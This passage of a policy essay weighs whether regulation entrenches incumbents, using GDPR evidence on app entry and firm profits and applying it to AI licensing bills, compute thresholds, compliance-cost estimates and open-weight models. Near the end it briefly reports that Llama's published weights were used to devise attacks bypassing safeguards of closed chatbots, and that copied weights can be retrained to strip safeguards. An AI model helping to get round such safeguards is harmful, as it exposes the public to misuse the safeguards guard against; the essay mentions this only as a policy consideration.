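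In their model, a fall in entry can matter more than the loss of existing apps because developers must guess an app's revenue before building it. If an app costs $10,000 to develop, developers will build it when they expect it to earn more than that. If the law then adds $2,000 to the cost and cuts revenue by $1,000, they will build only apps they would have expected to earn more than $13,000 without the law. Because their guesses are often wrong, some of the apps they abandon would have become hits. The owner of an existing app already knows what it earns and has paid to develop it, so only apps that earn too little to justify the cost of compliance should leave.

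The data on new apps fit this prediction. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. If success had been easy to foresee, developers would mostly have dropped the apps that were going to fail. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%. This estimate comes from their model of how people choose apps and excludes the value of better privacy.

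A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford disputes that the GDPR caused so many apps to disappear. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy rules. According to the critique, Google then carried out the first large clear-out in its app store's ten years. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 in one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR deadline. Apple's store, where the GDPR applied equally, had no comparable fall. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but judged that they came too early or too late to explain the spike in exits.

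The comparison with Apple casts serious doubt on the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it is less decisive about whether the law removed any. Apple had always charged developers a yearly fee and cleared out old apps, so its store had fewer abandoned apps to lose. On Google's store, an abandoned app could disappear because its owner would not update it for the GDPR or because Google deleted it, and the total number of apps does not distinguish the two. Either way, losing apps that nobody maintained would have done little to reduce competition.

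The fall in new apps is more relevant to competition, but the critique offers another explanation for that too. Google had tightened its review of new apps and changed its search results, which may have discouraged developers from launching. Janßen and colleagues do have some direct evidence of the law's effect. They surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey confirms that the GDPR deterred some products, but not that it halved entry. It also missed developers who had already left the business.

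### Profits

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) estimated the GDPR's effect on company finances worldwide in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*. Frey and Presidente reported from this research in *The GDPR effect* that companies targeting EU markets had lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales.

The journal version, published two years later, gives much smaller figures. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) used accounts from 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries outside the EU. They measured a firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its industry's consumer sales that went to EU households in 2010. They compared more and less exposed firms before and after 2018, controlling for anything that affected a country's broad sector as a whole in a given year.

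Frey and Presidente found no statistically significant effect on profits across all the firms. Among technology firms, those in industries one standard deviation more exposed to the GDPR had 2.1% lower profits but no change in sales. Their one-off expenses rose by more than a fifth and their wage bills by about a tenth, which suggests that they were paying to comply rather than losing customers. Frey and Presidente found no significant effect when they repeated the test on manufacturing and mining companies, which the law should affect less.

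Frey and Presidente's evidence that the GDPR hurt small firms more is weaker than their paper's summary suggests. When size is measured by sales, small and large firms lost about equally. When it is measured by employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms, and when it is measured by assets, only small firms had a significant loss. The database contains too few small and unproductive firms, and Frey and Presidente urge caution about these results.

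The loss of profits was detectable in 2017, as firms prepared for the deadline, but was no longer statistically significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente conclude that most of the costs were probably temporary. That conclusion is reassuring for firms that had already redesigned their systems, but a company founded in 2020 still had to build or buy compliant ones.

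## The argument applied to AI licences, compute thresholds and open-weight models

The GDPR covers almost any firm that handles Europeans' personal data, however small, but most of the leading AI laws and bills cover only the few companies that train the largest models. Licences and compute thresholds could affect entrants, mainly well-funded developers that want to train a model to rival OpenAI's or Google's. Rules on open-weight models could also affect start-ups that build products on a model someone else has trained.

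### Approval before release

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

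Approval requirements hurt entrants mainly by delaying them. Suppose a newcomer and an established developer each spend $20 million a month, and approval takes six months. Both spend $120 million while they wait, but the established developer can keep selling its previous model, while the newcomer has to raise the whole sum from investors. If better models usually appear within a year, the newcomer also loses half the time its model could have earned money.

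The evidence on medical devices suggests that such delays are worst when the regulator has not published objective criteria. No such criteria exist for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval could work, concedes that writing a reliable list of requirements may be the hardest problem. American rules for large passenger aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions that regulators have refined over decades, but tests of AI models usually become useless within a few years because new models solve them.

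Like R Street, Vipra and Korinek worried about entrenchment when the heads of OpenAI and Google asked for more regulation in 2023. They noted that Google's chief executive had cited the GDPR as a template for AI rules, a position some analysts attributed to Google's greater ability to comply.

The case for approval rests on the harm that products can do without it. In 1937 the US company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. It had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* draws a parallel with AI developers that choose their own safety tests while competition tempts them to skimp on testing.

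Its proposed scheme is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a high compute threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements the model must meet and the experiments that would show it meets them. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for release.

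The report notes that very few companies can afford to train such models anyway. It forecast that a single leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A licence requirement would make little difference to a small start-up that could never have raised that sum. But in a market with few sellers, the loss of even one entrant can raise prices, as in Ryan's simulation of the cement industry.

Requiring approval could also slow the leading companies more than their followers. The first company to apply with a new kind of model would have to work out with the regulator what counts as safe, and later applicants could learn from its case, as later applicants did with medical devices. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. If such limits constrained only the most advanced developers, their competitors would have time to catch up.

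The effect of a licence also depends on what it replaces. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. By mid-2026 the government's AI testing centre had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. An entrant without such an agreement might prefer a written procedure with a right to apply.

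Large AI companies support some rules and resist others. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Yet New York's legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluations from their AI law after fierce opposition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. CSIS finds that most of the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what leading companies already did. Such rules cost those companies little, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict, but they would harm smaller rivals only if those rivals were covered too.

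### Whom the thresholds cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

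According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of these models would come under the strictest tier of the EU's AI Act, which starts at 10²⁵ operations and has no revenue threshold. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and the true numbers may be higher.

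Critics of these laws can still argue that the thresholds hold a company back just as it becomes a serious competitor. The American payroll evidence on mid-sized firms supports this argument in general, but whether it matters for AI depends on how large the compliance costs are.

### What compliance might cost

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. It costed the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, the most demanding version under negotiation at the time, so the figures do not describe the law the EU eventually passed.

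The estimate assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months, paid at San Francisco rates. It adds an outside evaluation, which some models would have to repeat, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. These components give the following totals:

| Operations used in training | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
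| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compliance is almost a fixed cost here. The largest model requires 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance costs are only 72% higher. Compliance costs as a share of investment are therefore 19 times as high for the developer of the smallest model. Critics are right that the burden is disproportionate, but even the higher share is small.

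The shares depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society assigned the full purchase price of the chips to a single model, although developers can reuse chips or rent them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a much lower figure, about $100 million for training with 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and €1.41 million would be about 1.5% of that. The estimate for the smallest model also includes €41 million for staff, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. A start-up that trained the same model for a total of €10 million would spend about 8% of that on compliance.

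The Future Society calls its calculations back-of-the-envelope, and used them to argue for stricter binding rules for models from 10²⁴ operations upwards. It said it had great confidence that these rules would not hinder innovation. The estimate leaves out the cost of delayed releases and of features that developers have to drop.

Even the highest estimate of compliance costs is modest when applied to SB 53. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.3% of it on compliance for each new model, or 3% if the true cost were ten times as high. The higher share could matter to a company with thin margins, but computing and staff would remain far larger obstacles to entry.

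Forecasts of compliance costs can be far too low. PerceptIn, a small company that deploys self-driving vehicles, budgeted about $10,000 per deployment for compliance and spent $344,000, about 34 times as much. If the Future Society's highest figure were too low by the same factor, compliance would cost about €49 million per model. That would be 2.4% of the investment as the Future Society counts it, but around half of the $100 million training cost. Nothing suggests that the same factor applies, however. PerceptIn is one company, and it was using AI in vehicles, an activity that SB 53 does not regulate. The example is more relevant to laws that cover everyone who uses AI for a risky purpose, under which a small firm may face the full cost with no exemption.

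Neither figure measures whether an AI law has kept firms out or made the market more concentrated. That question remains open, partly because the laws are so new. European regulators gained the power to enforce the rules for the largest models only in August 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Researchers will also have few companies to study and no obvious comparison group, since most large developers want to sell in California and Europe.

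### Growing past a threshold

In the earlier example of a $2 million rule, a firm that crossed a $50 million threshold had to grow by about 27% to recover the cost. With the threshold at $500 million, it would have to grow by only 2.7%. Firms therefore have little reason to stop growing just below a high threshold. Illinois also gives a developer that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days before the requirement for yearly independent audits applies.

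Legislators have set different size thresholds for regulating developers. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal law would entirely exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as large. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also varied its duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revenue exemption can help competition but still exempt a dangerous model, because a start-up may train a very powerful model with investors' money before it has any sales.

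As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $12.5 million in 2029. SB 53's revenue threshold would still exempt a small developer from the main duties. The EU's law protects small developers less, though its AI Office can exempt individual models. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, combined its compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million, adjusted for inflation, so that cheaper computing would not bring in smaller companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

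Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones. Michigan's H.B. 4668 partly addresses that concern. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. New developers might use cheap, capable models to challenge the incumbents, so extending the rules to such models would close a safety gap but increase the risk of deterring entry.

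### Letting AI do the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that the cost of obeying a given rule will fall as AI improves. AI systems could test other models for weaknesses, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and track changes in the law. Small developers would gain most, because they would no longer need a large compliance team. However, some tests will still need people, and data centres will still need physical security.

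The paper proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, so that they don't impose costs too early. Its example is a restriction on exporting the weights of certain dangerous models. The restriction would take effect only after the government found an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model and had error rates of 1% or less. This condition would limit the cost for every developer, whereas thresholds only determine which developers have to pay it.

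Harmful abilities could appear before the automated test does, leaving the law inactive when people need it. Competition could also suffer if only a few companies sold the approved tools, because an entrant might then have to buy its compliance software from the companies it was trying to challenge.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, repair faults and withdraw the model. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has copied the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, even if the company later deletes the original file.

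A rule's effect on open-weight models depends on whether the developer has to act before or after releasing the weights. A developer can test a model, report the results and publish a safety plan before release, so duties like those in SB 53 leave open release possible. After release, the developer cannot monitor every user or switch off every copy, so if a law requires either, the only way to comply is to keep the weights private. SB 1047 proposed a shutdown duty that extended to modified versions of a model. According to CSIS, the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contain nothing similar.

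The entrenchment argument is more persuasive for open-weight models than for compute thresholds, because a small developer cannot meet an impossible duty however much it spends. A ban on open weights would also hurt start-ups that build on free models instead of training their own large ones. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek found intense competition among models less advanced than the leading ones, many of them open. They also warned that a company relying on another company's closed model can lose its business if the provider cuts off access. Without open weights, more start-ups would face that risk.

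The studies of other industries offer little direct evidence on open-weight models, since none measured a ban on giving a product away. The closest parallel is the GDPR, which favoured firms that could keep data in-house. A law that made developers liable for everything others did with their weights could similarly favour firms that keep their models in-house.

In July 2026 the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defended open release while conceding that it carries risks. OpenAI was missing from the signers in early reports but included in later ones, so it may have joined after the letter was first published. The signers have commercial interests in open release, so their support for it is no better evidence about competition than OpenAI's earlier support for licensing. A company that sells chips or computing time gains when more people run their own models, and a developer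 that is behind can push down a leader's prices by giving away a similar model.

The main safety argument for restricting open-weight models is that their release is permanent. A company that discovers its closed model helps people make weapons can withdraw it the same day, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Publishing one model's weights can also make closed models less secure. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose developers had kept their own weights private. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one.

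Restrictions need not cover every open model. The export law in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* would apply only to models that cost more than $10 million in computing and substantially helped someone without advanced training who was trying to engineer a pathogen. Most open models might remain free to circulate, but developers would still have to find out whether the law covered theirs. Current tests rely heavily on human experts, whom a large firm could afford but a smaller one might not.

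Regulators could also make developers of the most advanced models wait, perhaps six months, before publishing the weights. This would give others time to prepare for the model's abilities. Unless the rule also delayed closed release, the developer could sell access in the meantime, and start-ups that needed the weights would have to pay for that access or wait.
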